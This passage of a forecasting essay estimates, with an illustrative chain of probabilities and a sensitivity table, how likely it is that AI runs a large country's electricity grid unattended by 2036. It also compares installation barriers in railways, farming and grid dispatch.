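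People who expect fast change can rightly point out that AI could speed up part of this work. Adapting software to 150 national variants is mostly engineering, which AI agents are becoming good at, and they could also prepare much of the paperwork for authorisation. But Railway PRO reports that design and authorisation each account for 20% to 30% of the cost of fitting trains, and implementation for 40% to 50%. Even if AI made design and authorisation free, the cost of implementation would remain.

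Both sides could be right about different systems. A program that dispatches power stations can use existing connections, while a driverless railway needs new sensors on thousands of trains. The need to install equipment is therefore a much stronger reason to expect delay in railways and farming than in grid dispatch, where proving that the program works and getting permission to use it matter more.

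### An illustrative estimate

Multiplying probabilities makes it easier to see where people disagree. Take the claim that AI will run at least one large country's electricity grid unattended by the end of 2036. The figures below are round numbers chosen to show the method, and nobody has measured them:

- Capable: AI can run the grid in normal and abnormal conditions (0.8).
- Shown safe: if so, engineers can produce convincing evidence of it (0.5).
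- Permitted: if they can, a regulator allows unattended operation (0.5).
- Rolled out: if it does, the operator has the system running across the country in time (0.4).

probability = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. "Permitted" is therefore the chance that a controller will be allowed to operate once engineers have shown it to be safe, which should be much higher than the chance for controllers in general.

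| Assumptions | Capable | Shown safe | Permitted | Rolled out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8% |
| AI is certain to be capable | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Rollout is twice as likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Fast case throughout | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Slow case throughout | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Supervised operation instead | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 40% |
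| Unattended, but by the end of 2030 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

With the starting figures, being certain that AI will be capable adds only two percentage points to the estimate, because capability was already the most likely step. So someone who expects general AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2034 could give similar answers for 2036 if they agree about the other steps. They would disagree much more if the person expecting it in 2028 also expected AI to speed up proof and installation, as in the fast case.

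Changing the claim affects the result more than most single changes to the figures. If certified operators may stay on duty and intervene, proof and permission become much easier, and the result rises from 8% to 40%. If the claim also covers transport and food production, the result would fall to 2%, assuming a 50% chance that AI also runs transport once it runs the grid, and a 50% chance that it then runs food production too. Those chances are generous given how many farms there are.

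A chain like this can also make an event look less likely than it is, because it counts only one route. For example, a government might allow an unproven controller during a war or a severe staff shortage. If the chance of permission is 0.1 when AI is capable but nobody has shown it to be safe, this second route adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 1.6 percentage points. That raises the total to 9.6%, of which the second route makes up a sixth.
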